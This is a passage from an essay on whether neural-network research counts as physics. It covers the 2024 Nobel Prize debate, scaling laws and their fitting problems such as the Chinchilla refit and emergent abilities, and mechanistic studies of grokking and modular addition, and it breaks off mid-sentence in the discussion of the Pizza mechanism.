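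Nobel's will provides for a prize for a "discovery or invention within the field of physics", according to the Nobel Foundation's page *About the prize*, so Hopfield and Hinton didn't need to have discovered a new fact about nature. The committee has often rewarded inventions. Pyotr Kapitsa won a share of the 1978 prize for "basic inventions and discoveries" in low-temperature physics, according to the University of Granada's *Premios Nobel en Fisica en el periodo 1973 2023* (2025). The 2009 prize, described in Quality Magazine's *CCD inventors awarded Nobel Prize*, was for optical fibres and the light sensor used in digital cameras, and the 2014 prize was for blue light-emitting diodes. But all these inventions control light, electricity or very cold matter, so these precedents don't establish that a program that runs on any computer is an invention "within the field of physics".

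A better reply is that Hopfield's ideas led to discoveries about nature. Theorists extended his model so that its resting states form a continuous ring instead of separate points. Such a network can keep track of the direction an animal is facing, which varies smoothly through a full circle. Bialek reports that neuroscientists have found neurons in the fly brain that seem to behave this way and are arranged in a ring. *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* (Yampolskaya and Mehta, 2025) describes further uses, including models of how cells become specialised and how molecules assemble themselves. The fly's ring is good evidence that Hopfield's approach can describe living things. It does less to justify Hinton's award, and the Academy rewarded both men for making machine learning possible, not for discoveries about biology.

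### Computer science, physics or both

Sabine Hossenfelder, a physicist in Munich, told Scientific American that the research "falls into the field of computer science". Computer science has its own leading prize, the Turing Award, which Hinton had already won in 2018. The astrophysicist Stacy McGaugh (2024) wrote in *A Nobel prize in physics for something that is not physics* that programming computers is "no more physics than teaching a horse to count". He also rejected the argument that machine learning is physics because its models use equations from physics. Molecules are made of atoms, he wrote, but that doesn't make all of chemistry atomic physics. The 4gravitons blogger similarly argued that it would be odd to call genetic algorithms biology just because they improve computer programs by imitating evolution.

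McGaugh is right that borrowed equations aren't enough to make research physics. The calculation of memory capacity is harder to dismiss, because Amit and his colleagues borrowed a method for solving the equations and learned something new with it. Calling the work computer science doesn't show that it isn't physics. The Harvard physicist Matt Strassler said that it combined physics, mathematics, computer science and neuroscience, and so "belongs to all of these fields".

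Hopfield has long defined physics by its approach, and he called his Nobel lecture *Physics is a point of view*. In *Reflections on the APS and the Evolution of Physics*, an essay written after his year as president of the American Physical Society, he recalls turning from crystals to biological matter in 1970. Most physicists thought he was leaving physics, but he thought he had only moved to the physics of a different material. He took his later election as an officer of the society as a sign that others had come to agree.

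Some history supports him. Bialek notes that physicists once mocked the study of solids as "squalid state physics", and it is now one of the largest fields in the discipline. But solids are matter, as proteins are, so physicists could accept the study of solids without defining physics by its approach alone.

Hopfield's definition of physics is also broad. A physiologist who takes a heart apart, experiments on it and builds an accurate quantitative model of how it pumps meets the definition, but most people would call the result biology. Hopfield might not object, since he told *Physics Today*, the magazine of the American Institute of Physics, that he was "one of the welcomers" on the question of how broadly to define physics. His definition is consistent, but it counts much of quantitative science as physics, so calling neural-network research physics doesn't distinguish it from neighbouring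 fields.

The 4gravitons blogger proposed a narrower test, that physicists are people who study under other physicists and go on to work with them. Hopfield passes easily, but Hinton's case is uncertain. University departments probably use a similar test to decide who is a physicist, but it makes the status of an idea depend on who had it. For example, Hinton and Sejnowski invented the Boltzmann machine together, though only Sejnowski had learned from Hopfield.

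### The physics that did not win

Some objectors also regretted what the Nobel committee had passed over. Hossenfelder said that Nobel day is a rare occasion when friends and family remember they know a physicist and ask about the prize, "but not this year". McGaugh had expected an award for laboratory physics and took this one as another sign that physics had lost its way. *Artificial Intelligence Didn't Deserve the Physics Nobel Prize* lists overlooked candidates, including quantum computers, materials that bend light in strange ways, and the Aharonov–Bohm effect, in which charged particles respond to a magnetic field in a region they never enter.

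Every award passes over other candidates, so physicists have a special grievance only if the winning work isn't physics. Durrani (2024), in *AI enters the fold with the 2024 Nobel Prize for Physics*, held that it is. He and his colleagues at the magazine Physics World had predicted that other research would win, but he thought the committee was perfectly right. He wrote that physicists would have complained about being overlooked if Hopfield and Hinton had won the medicine prize instead.

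The committee can also make up for an omission in a later year. The 2025 prize, listed in physics.info's *People in Physics*, went to John Clarke, Michel Devoret and John Martinis for showing quantum effects in an electric circuit, work that underlies one of the main kinds of quantum computer. Hossenfelder's complaint about publicity is still fair, though, because many people pay attention to physics on only one day a year, and in 2024 they heard about artificial intelligence that day.

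### Building networks and studying them

Hopfield and Hinton won for using physics to build neural networks. Researchers who call their work "physics of AI" mostly study networks that engineers have already built and trained. The prize does not show that this study is physics, just as the use of quantum mechanics to design the transistor does not make the study of software quantum physics.

The science writer Anil Ananthaswamy told Scientific American that the link to physics became more tenuous with feed-forward networks, in which signals travel only from input to output. The link to biology has weakened too. Today's networks are trained by backpropagation, which Sara Solla of Northwestern University called "a totally unrealistic mechanism in a real brain", so the fly's ring of neurons can't be used to defend research on these networks.

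In 2016, Hopfield and Dmitry Krotov replaced the squares in Hopfield's earlier energy formula with steeper functions, which let a network store far more patterns. Later researchers found a mathematical connection between such networks and attention, the operation a transformer uses to select the relevant parts of a text. The connection helps explain one component of a language model, but not what the model has learned.

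The calculation of memory capacity is a closer precedent, because Amit and his colleagues took a network as given and asked how it would behave. Their task was easier in one respect because Hopfield had written down a formula for every connection. Haim Sompolinsky, one of those colleagues, told Physics Today that Hopfield had reversed the usual problem. Physicists normally know the interactions and look for the states that result, but Hopfield started with the states he wanted and looked for interactions that would produce them. Someone who studies a trained language model faces the usual problem, with billions of known connections and no simple formula behind them.

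Sankar Das Sarma, a physicist at the University of Maryland, calls the success of these networks "a huge physical phenomenon, waiting to be understood by us". Lenka Zdeborová, who studies the statistical physics of computation in Lausanne, says machine learning needs physicists' way of thinking. Bialek says that if abilities emerge in a network, a physicist will ask for the order parameter, a quantity like *m* that measures how much order there is. He thinks this makes the question more precise, but doesn't yet know whether it will bring insight. Hopfield told the magazine that no horde of people was working on the biggest questions "because nobody knows where to start".

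## Scaling laws: does a regular curve amount to a law of nature?

Researchers who study scaling measure neural networks without looking inside them, much as physicists related the pressure of a gas to its volume long before anyone could count molecules. The researchers train many networks of different sizes on different amounts of text, record the final loss of each, and look for a curve through the points. The curves are surprisingly regular, but it is less clear how far they hold beyond the measured points or why they have the shape they do.

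### What doubling a network does to its loss

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). If it assigns probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. Researchers average this loss over a large amount of text that the model was not trained on. An average loss of 3 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of *e*<sup>−3</sup>, or about 5 per cent.

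Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on text from some 20 million web pages. When a network of *N* parameters had plenty of text to learn from, its loss *L* closely followed

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8\times10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

This is a power law, which forms a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Doubling *N* multiplies the loss by 2<sup>−0.076</sup>, or 0.95. A loss of 3 would fall to 2.85, and the typical probability the network assigns to the right token would rise from 5.0 to 5.8 per cent. Each further doubling lowers the loss by another 5 per cent, so halving the loss would require a network about 9,000 times as large.

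The loss fell in the same way with more text (with an exponent of 0.095) and with more computation (0.050). The network's shape had little effect on the loss, even when the team changed the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40. But networks of different depths fell on one line only when the team left out of its count the parameters that turn tokens into lists of numbers. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* warns that most quantities in a network follow no simple law, or don't seem to until someone plots them against the right variable.

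Kaplan and colleagues compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without regard to its molecules. They hoped someone would find the "statistical mechanics" underlying their formulas, and admitted they had no solid theory for any of them. They also noted that two of the formulas contradict each other at around a trillion parameters, so at least one must fail by that size.

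### Bigger networks or more text

Training a network with *N* parameters on *D* tokens of text takes roughly 6*ND* arithmetic operations. Anyone with a fixed computing budget therefore has to choose between a larger network and more text. According to the 2020 formulas, the best use of ten times the computation was to make the network about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Several companies then built very large models and trained each on about 300 billion tokens.

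Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a different conclusion after training more than 400 models at the AI company DeepMind. They fitted

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*E* is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because nobody can predict every word of a text. The second and third terms are the loss added by limited network size and limited text. Two other methods of analysis, which did not use this formula, led to nearly the same recommendation. Network size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the computation should go into a network about 3.2 times larger and 3.2 times as much text.

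Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement partly on the learning rate, which engineers lower gradually over a training run. The earlier team had planned every run for the same length and estimated the effect of less text from the loss partway through. The learning rate is still high at that point, so the loss is worse than in a run planned to end there. This made small amounts of text look less useful than they were.

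"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" tested its advice on balancing model size and training data by training a new model, Chinchilla, on the same computing budget as DeepMind's Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, against 60.0 per cent for Gopher. The paper had made a real prediction before an expensive experiment that could have contradicted it. But the experiment was a single comparison, and it was not perfectly controlled, because the team trained Chinchilla with a newer version of the training rule that improved the loss by itself.

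### A fit that stopped too early

The formula's published constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in one of the original graphs, and refitted the formula to them. The published constants implied that a model like Chinchilla should have about 70 tokens per parameter, but its makers had used 20. The published error range was also so narrow that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

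There were two causes. The paper had rounded an exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone inflates the third term by about 13 per cent. And the program that searched for the best constants had stopped before it found them, because its authors had averaged the errors over the data points when they should have added them up. One of the original authors confirmed this. The corrected formula is

$$L(N,D) = 1.82 + \frac{482}{N^{0.348}} + \frac{2085}{D^{0.366}}$$

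The fitted formula shows why Chinchilla does better than Gopher. Gopher's penalties are 0.05 for size and 0.13 for text, a total of 0.18. Chinchilla's are about 0.08 each, a total of 0.16 for roughly the same computation. The best split of computation makes the two penalties nearly equal, which at this scale means about 20 tokens per parameter. The other two methods give a similar ratio.

So the advice held up, but the constants changed. This matters if the constants are read as facts about the world. The original paper interpreted *E* as the entropy of natural text, a measure of how unpredictable writing is. A correction that had nothing to do with writing changed the estimate of *E* from 1.69 to 1.82.

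### Five constants and an elephant

Enrico Fermi liked to quote the mathematician John von Neumann's remark that he could fit an elephant with four adjustable constants and make it wiggle its trunk with five. The 2022 formula has five adjustable constants, so a sceptic can say that researchers have fitted a flexible curve to some points and called it a law.

The two formulas above show why this is a serious objection. Suppose that text is unlimited and a network grows from 100 million parameters to a billion. Loss falls by 16 per cent under the 2020 formula and by 17 per cent under the corrected 2022 formula, so the two would be hard to tell apart. For the next tenfold increase, the falls are 16 and 9 per cent. As networks grow without limit, the loss under the 2020 formula approaches zero, which is impossible for real text.

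Later work has supported the advice on dividing computation more than it has supported the formula. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the advice holds up well. But engineers often depart from it on purpose, because it is meant to minimize loss for a fixed training budget, and a smaller model takes less computation to run after training, as Kaplan and colleagues had already noted. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

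The formula does worst in such lopsided cases. It adds the two penalties, which implies that the benefit of a larger network doesn't depend on the amount of text. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) found in 404 training runs that it does, and that increasing both together helps more than the sum allows. The paper added a sixth constant by raising the sum of the two penalties to an adjustable power. For the largest models in a second set of runs, none of which were used in the fit, this cut the average error from 5.2 to 0.7 per cent. On the first set it made almost no difference for the largest models (2.5 against 2.3 per cent), though it helped elsewhere. At the scale of today's largest models, the best ratios of text to size under the old and new formulas differ by a factor of 100.

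A better formula doesn't remove the difficulty, because the same formula can fit the same points with different constants. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the 2022 formula to four published sets of training runs by the usual method. They then searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as well, and extended the curves to 300 times the largest amount of computation in the data. The curves with the highest and lowest losses differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the computation needed to reach a given loss. Some of this difference arose because the usual method had missed the best fit by between 2 and 180 per cent. But on an artificial set of points, two fits within 1 per cent of the best possible still differed by a factor of 75.

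Defenders can answer this objection with some striking forecasts. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It used a simpler curve with only three constants and built the small models by the same recipe as the large one. The curve predicted a result well beyond the data used to fit it. But this is one success that the company chose to publish, and outsiders can't tell how many other forecasts failed. Overall, the objection is weak for predictions that go a short way beyond the data or keep the recipe fixed, but strong for the constants themselves and for distant predictions with a new recipe.

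### Kepler and Ohm

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* responds to the charge that scaling laws are just curve-fitting by arguing that an unexplained regularity can be good science. Johannes Kepler, Robert Boyle and Georg Ohm all found regularities that other people explained later.

Kepler's third law, published in 1619, is also a power law. If a planet's average distance from the Sun is *a* times the Earth's, its year lasts *a*<sup>3/2</sup> Earth years. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far away, so its year should last 11.9 Earth years, which matches observation. Kepler knew of only six planets, but Uranus, discovered in 1781 at 19.2 times the Earth's distance, fitted the law too, with a year of 84 Earth years. By then Newton had shown that the exponent of 3/2 follows from the inverse-square law of gravity, and that the constant in front depends on the mass of the Sun. The same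 exponent therefore holds for the moons of Jupiter, with Jupiter's mass in place of the Sun's.

No scaling exponent has this kind of generality. In *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, a review written for physicists, Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) put the word "laws" in quotation marks. They note that the exponents can change with how the network learns and how researchers prepare the data, and that even the form of the curve may be an artefact of fits with too little freedom. The best balance between network size and amount of training text changes less from one kind of data to another. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their analysis on computer code, the best network size grew as computation to the power 0.53, close to the 0.50 they found for web pages.

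Ohm's law is a closer match. The current through a wire is proportional to the voltage across it, but the resistance depends on the metal, and someone has to measure it. The law also fails for many devices, such as a lamp's filament, which resists more as it heats up. Physicists still find the law indispensable, and Paul Drude gave a first explanation in terms of moving electrons in 1900, more than seventy years after Ohm's measurements.

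Ohm also fitted the wrong curve first. In 1825 he published a logarithmic formula for how the current weakens as the wire gets longer. It matched his readings, but his batteries had been losing strength while he worked, and the formula gave a negative current for a long enough wire. The next year he used a steadier source and found the correct relation, in which the current is a constant divided by the total resistance. Rather like Ohm's first formula, the 2020 scaling formula fitted well but went wrong at the extremes, partly because of how the experiments were run, and a new formula replaced it in 2022.

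### Where an exponent might come from

An explanation of scaling should derive its exponents, as Newton derived the 3/2 in Kepler's third law. Ideally, it would let someone calculate the exponent from a collection of text before training anything. The theory available to Hoffmann and colleagues suggested exponents of about 1/2 for both network size and amount of text, well above what they found. Later explanations start from the data or from the way networks store information.

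Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed an explanation from the geometry of the data, in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (2020). A photograph has millions of pixels, but a set of photographs of one chair varies in only a few ways, such as the angle and the lighting. The number of independent ways is the dimension *d* of the data. Their argument has three steps:

1. A network with *N* parameters can divide the range of possible data into about *N* small regions. The width of each region then shrinks as *N*<sup>−1/*d*</sup>.
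2. Within a region the network approximates the right answer by a straight line or flat surface, and misses by an amount proportional to the width squared.
3. The loss is proportional to the square of the miss, so it goes as the fourth power of the width, or *N*<sup>−4/*d*</sup>.

They tested this on artificial tasks where they could vary *d*, measured *d* and the exponent separately, and found that the two matched. The theory had no free constant that could be adjusted to produce a match, so this was a proper test. The theory is harder to test on real text, because researchers have to estimate the text's dimension from inside a network they have already trained. The result also depends on how the curve is fitted. The exponent of 0.076 from 2020 implies that text has about 53 dimensions, while the 0.34 from 2022 implies about 12, and most of that gap comes from whether the formula includes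 *E*.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), the prize runner-up by Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore, looks for the cause of scaling laws inside the network. A network represents a feature, such as "this word is a city", as a direction in a space with *m* dimensions, where *m* is the network's width. It needs far more features than it has dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles, and features interfere with one another. This crowding is called superposition. For two random directions, the average squared overlap is exactly 1/*m*, so doubling the width halves the interference.

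The three researchers varied the crowding in a toy model. With little crowding, the network kept the most common features and ignored the rest, and the loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did. With heavy crowding, the loss fell roughly as 1/*m* for many different frequency distributions. They also measured publicly available language models and found heavy crowding. In these models, the loss above its floor fell as width increased, with an exponent of about 0.9, close to the expected 1.

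The exponent of 1 comes from geometry, but the floor and height of the curve are fitted. One can also check the theory against the 2022 models. Between a model with 73 million parameters and one with 6.8 billion, the width grew by a factor of 5.6 and the number of parameters by a factor of 93, so size grew as the width to the power 2.6. A loss proportional to 1/*m* would therefore give an exponent for size of 1/2.6, or 0.38. The corrected measurement is close, at 0.35 with a standard error of 0.02, but it was published the year before the theory, so the 0.38 can't count as a forecast.

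Francesco Cagnetta and colleagues came nearest to Newton's standard in *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the Statistics of Natural Language* (2026). They used two measurable facts about text. The first is that words far apart have less to do with each other, with a correlation that falls as *n*<sup>−*b*</sup> at a distance of *n* tokens. The second is that a longer context makes the next token easier to predict, and the remaining benefit of still more context shrinks as *n*<sup>−*c*</sup>. A sample of *D* tokens contains random noise of about 1/√*D*, which hides any weaker correlation. A network can therefore learn to use context only up to a distance of about *D*<sup>1/(2*b*)</sup>, and its avoidable loss falls as

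$$D^{-c/(2b)}$$

If *b* were 1 and *c* were 0.4, for instance, the exponent would be 0.2. The team estimated *b* and *c* for simple children's stories and for Wikipedia articles, trained networks of two designs on each, and reported that the losses fell as predicted. They did not fit the exponent to the training results. But almost every long passage of text occurs only once, so estimating *c* requires a language model, and the prediction therefore depends partly on a trained network. It also covers only how the loss changes with the amount of text, not with the size of the network.

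These explanations are compatible, since size and text could limit a network for different reasons. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* concludes that nobody can yet reliably predict the exponents across realistic settings, and cites the work on language statistics as recent progress.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

Even a fully explained law for the loss might tell us little about what a model can do. Kaplan and colleagues compared the loss to the size of an economy, which can grow smoothly while particular inventions come and go. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum. If a model improves from guessing one in ten of these answers correctly to getting them all right, its loss on those tokens falls by 2.3, but its average loss falls by only 0.00023, too little to notice on a graph.

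Jason Wei and colleagues, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), collected dozens of tasks on which smaller models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until they reached about 13 billion parameters, then improved sharply. They called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, and argued that one can't predict such abilities by extrapolating from small models.

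Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps often come from the scoring. Suppose that an answer has ten tokens and earns a point only if all ten are right:

| Chance of each token being right | Loss per token | Chance of all ten being right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 35% |
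| 95% | 0.05 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 90% |

The first two columns change steadily, while the third stays near zero and then rises sharply. When the three researchers gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, most of the suddenness disappeared. When they used more test questions, small models that had seemed to score zero did slightly better than chance. They also made simple image networks show "emergent" abilities by scoring them harshly.

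They were right that a jump in a score need not reflect a jump in the network. But someone who uses a model to do accounts needs every digit to be right, so the third column is what matters to them. Partial credit also doesn't smooth out every case. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that on some tasks models stay at chance until their loss falls below a certain value, even under smooth scoring. They also found that models of different sizes with the same loss did about equally well. If that holds generally, the loss carries information about behaviour, but researchers would still have to find the threshold for each task by experiment.

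Smooth curves may be compatible with sudden abilities. Eric Michaud, Ziming Liu, Uzay Girit and Max Tegmark suggested in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) that a network learns many separate skills, each abruptly and the most useful first. If the usefulness of the skills follows a power law, thousands of small jumps add up to a smooth power law in the loss. They built an artificial task on which this happens, but it is much less certain that language divides into such skills.

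Gopher and Chinchilla show how loosely loss and test scores can be connected. By the corrected formula, their losses differ by just over 1 per cent. On the multiple-choice test, Chinchilla scored 12 points higher than Gopher in college physics but 5 points lower in college mathematics. The formula gave no reason to expect either difference, though the drop in mathematics may be chance, since each subject has few questions.

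Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed earlier data on such tests in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025). They found that scores improved predictably in only 39 per cent of cases, and that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could reverse the trend.

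## Modular addition: a mechanism traced inside a small network

Mechanistic interpretability looks for the internal features and computations that produce a trained network's outputs, which scaling research leaves unexamined. One of its most thoroughly studied examples is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. Clocks use the modulus 12, so three hours after eleven o'clock it is two o'clock. The task is simple, but small networks learn it in a strange way that both interpretability researchers and physicists have tried to explain.

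### Right answers long after memorization

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in tables of arithmetic. Each number was a separate symbol with no digits, so a network could learn that 5 comes after 4 only from the equations. In the best-known run, they trained a network on half of all the divisions modulo 97. It got the training examples almost entirely right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it hardly improved for 100,000 steps and seemed able only to memorize, but after close to a million steps it was nearly perfect. This delayed improvement is called grokking.

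The delay depends strongly on the amount of training data. When networks learning to combine permutations trained on 25 to 30 per cent of the table, removing another 1 per cent lengthened the typical delay by 40 to 50 per cent. With weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, networks needed less than half as much data as with most other changes the team tried. On some tables, the networks never generalized. For *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, they only memorized the training examples, even with 95 per cent of the table.

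The team also found a hint about what the successful networks had learned. When they mapped the output weights of one network trained on modular addition, the numbers lay around a circle.

### Adding by turning

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how the network uses the circle. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113. It quickly memorized the training sums, and after about 10,000 steps it began to answer the rest correctly.

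The mechanism is easier to follow with a modulus of 7, as in the days of the week. Let Sunday be 0 and Friday 5. Four days after Friday is Tuesday, because 5 + 4 = 9, which leaves 2. The network would get there as follows:

1. It places the seven numbers around a circle, 51.4 degrees apart, and represents each one by the cosine and sine of its angle. For 5 these are −0.22 and −0.97, and for 4 they are −0.90 and −0.43.
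2. It combines them by a rule from school trigonometry, cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. This gives 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22. The matching rule for sines gives 0.97. These are the cosine and sine of 102.9 degrees, which is where 2 sits on the circle.
3. It gives every possible answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), where *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers. The score is largest, at exactly 1, when *c* is the right answer.
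4. It repeats all this on other circles, where each number is two or three places further round than the last instead of one, and adds up the scores.

The number of places is the frequency, *k*, and *w* is 2π*k* divided by the modulus. For 5 + 4, the scores are:

| Possible answer *c* | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
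| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

One circle is enough in principle to identify the right answer, but the margin can be small. The right answer scores 1, while the next-best answer scores 0.62 with a modulus of 7 and 0.998 with a modulus of 113. The next-best answer differs from circle to circle, so adding the scores from several circles makes the right answer stand out. The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed used five of 56 possible frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

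### Cutting out the rest

A wavy pattern in the weights might have been a by-product of something else. Nanda and colleagues therefore changed parts of the finished network and measured what happened to its loss:

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| Replace 433 of the 512 units in the middle layer with simple formulas in sines and cosines | 2.5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| Remove everything from the output scores except the five key frequencies | 0.7 × 10<sup>−7</sup> |
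| Keep only the ten directions in the middle layer that carry the sines and cosines of those frequencies | 1.2 × 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| Remove only those ten directions | 5.27 |

Without the ten directions the network does worse than guessing, since giving all 113 answers the same probability would produce a loss of 4.73. The third row is the most convincing evidence that the network uses the circles. Removing everything else reduced the loss by 70 per cent, when it should have ruined the network if the circles were a by-product. The discarded part was probably noise, some of it perhaps left over from memorizing.

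Knowing the mechanism, the team could also look for it earlier in training. They measured how well the network would do using only the five key frequencies, and how well it would do on its training examples without them. For the first 1,400 steps, the network memorized its training examples without using these frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 steps, it gradually came to rely on the circles, although its score on unseen sums barely changed. Weight decay then removed the memorized answers, and the score rose sharply. This supports the idea from the debate over emergent abilities that a sudden jump in a score can come from a gradual change inside the network.

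But Nanda and colleagues could give this explanation only in hindsight, because they needed the trained network to know which frequencies to track. They acknowledge that they can't predict when a network will grok.

### Points that behave like particles

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, a group of physicists at MIT, were more concerned with predicting this. In *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022), published eight months earlier, they asked how much data and time a network needs. They used what physicists call an effective theory, a description that keeps a few important variables and leaves out the rest. Here the variables were the positions of the numbers in the network's internal space.

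Their toy model learned ordinary addition. It adds the positions of two numbers, and a decoder turns the total into an answer. Suppose it handles only 0, 1, 2 and 3, at positions *x*<sub>0</sub> to *x*<sub>3</sub>. If the training examples include 0 + 2 and 1 + 1, which have the same answer, training pushes the two totals together until *x*<sub>0</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> = 2*x*<sub>1</sub>, so 1 sits halfway between 0 and 2. If they also include 0 + 3 and 1 + 2, then *x*<sub>0</sub> + *x*<sub>3</sub> = *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>, and all four numbers must be equally spaced. A network trained on 1 + 3 can then answer 2 + 2 without training on it, because both give the same total. If 1 + 1 were left out of training, the network could put 1 in the wrong place and still get every training example right.

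Liu and colleagues treated the positions as particles that pull on one another until such equations hold. They replaced the network's real loss with a simpler one:

$$\ell = \frac{\text{average of } |E_i + E_j - E_m - E_n|^2}{\sum_k |E_k|^2}$$

*E*<sub>i</sub> is the position of the number *i*, and the average is over all sets of training examples with *i* + *j* = *m* + *n*. For the numbers 0 to 9, the theory predicts that the examples fix the spacing only if they cover more than about 40 per cent of the table, and that learning gets faster above this threshold. Real networks had the same threshold. Their learning times followed the predicted trend but didn't match the predicted values, perhaps because the theory leaves out the decoder.

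The group also mapped how the outcome of training depends on its settings, much as a physicist maps the conditions under which water is ice, liquid or steam. They found four regions, in which networks generalize promptly, generalize late (grokking), only memorize, or fail even to memorize. Grokking lay between prompt generalization and memorization, so the group suspected that badly chosen settings cause it. When they randomly switched off a large share of one transformer's units during training, a standard way to discourage memorizing, the transformer generalized within 1,000 steps, without the delay. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, later produced grokking on purpose with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic.

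### A version solved on paper

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, found a version of the problem simple enough to solve with pencil and paper. Each unit in his two-layer network adds its inputs and squares the total. If the inputs are cosines, squaring does the trigonometry:

$$(\cos x + \cos y)^2 = \cos^2 x + \cos^2 y + \cos(x+y) + \cos(x-y)$$

Only cos(*x* + *y*) is useful. Gromov gave many units the same frequency but started their waves at different, random points. He then chose the weights of the last layer so that the useful terms add up and the others nearly cancel. This let him write down every parameter of a working network without training it. Ordinary gradient descent produced nearly the same parameters.

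His networks also grokked without weight decay, whereas Nanda and colleagues' networks needed it or something similar. The million-step run of 2022 had used no weight decay either. So weight decay speeds up grokking but isn't always necessary for it.

Other theorists explained why cosines appear. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates a theorem by Depen Morwani and colleagues about networks like Gromov's. If such a network has enough units and separates right answers from wrong ones by the widest possible margin, each unit must use a cosine of a single frequency, and together the units must cover every frequency.

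Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, went furthest in using the mathematics of physics. When vapour is compressed, droplets form and coexist with it until all the vapour has condensed. In their theory, units in the network's first layer change in a similar way as the amount of data grows. At first they all fluctuate around zero, then some specialize in a useful pattern while others don't, and eventually they all do. The three physicists calculated where this change begins for modular addition. But their theory describes networks after very long training, and by their own account, a simplification they made removes the difference between seen and unseen examples. The theory therefore explains when units specialize, but not why a network memorizes first.

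These accounts mostly answer different questions from the one Nanda and colleagues asked. Explaining how a trained network gets from 5 and 4 to 2 requires tracing the circles. Counting the equations supplied by the examples is more useful than studying the circles for explaining why a fifth of the table isn't enough. *Grokking modular arithmetic* and the theorem give reasons to expect circles before examining any network.

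Researchers have not agreed on one explanation for the delay. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes a competition between a memorizing circuit that forms quickly and a more efficient generalizing circuit that forms slowly. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) cites about twenty other papers on grokking, including ones that explain it by noise or by a change in the style of training. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) observed grokking in linear regression, a statistical method with no units or layers. The trigonometry therefore explains what one kind of network learns, but the cause of grokking must be more general. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) aims to connect the two lines of work by following two-layer networks from the start of training to the finished mechanism, in which each frequency contributes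 to the choice of answer.

### A clock and a pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that some networks don't do modular addition with the trigonometric method described above. They named that method, which Nanda and colleagues had found, the Clock, and called the alternative they discovered the Pizza.

A Pizza network also places the numbers on circles, but then it takes the point midway between the two numbers. For 5 and 4 in the example with seven days, the midpoint lies at 231.4 degrees, and doubling this angle gives 102.9 degrees once a full turn is removed, which is again the place of 2. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which slice of the pizza the midpoint is in. The weakness is that numbers on opposite sides of the circle have their midpoint at the centre, where all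 the slices meet. On a clock face, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 both land there, though the answers are 8 and 10. In general, the score for an answer is

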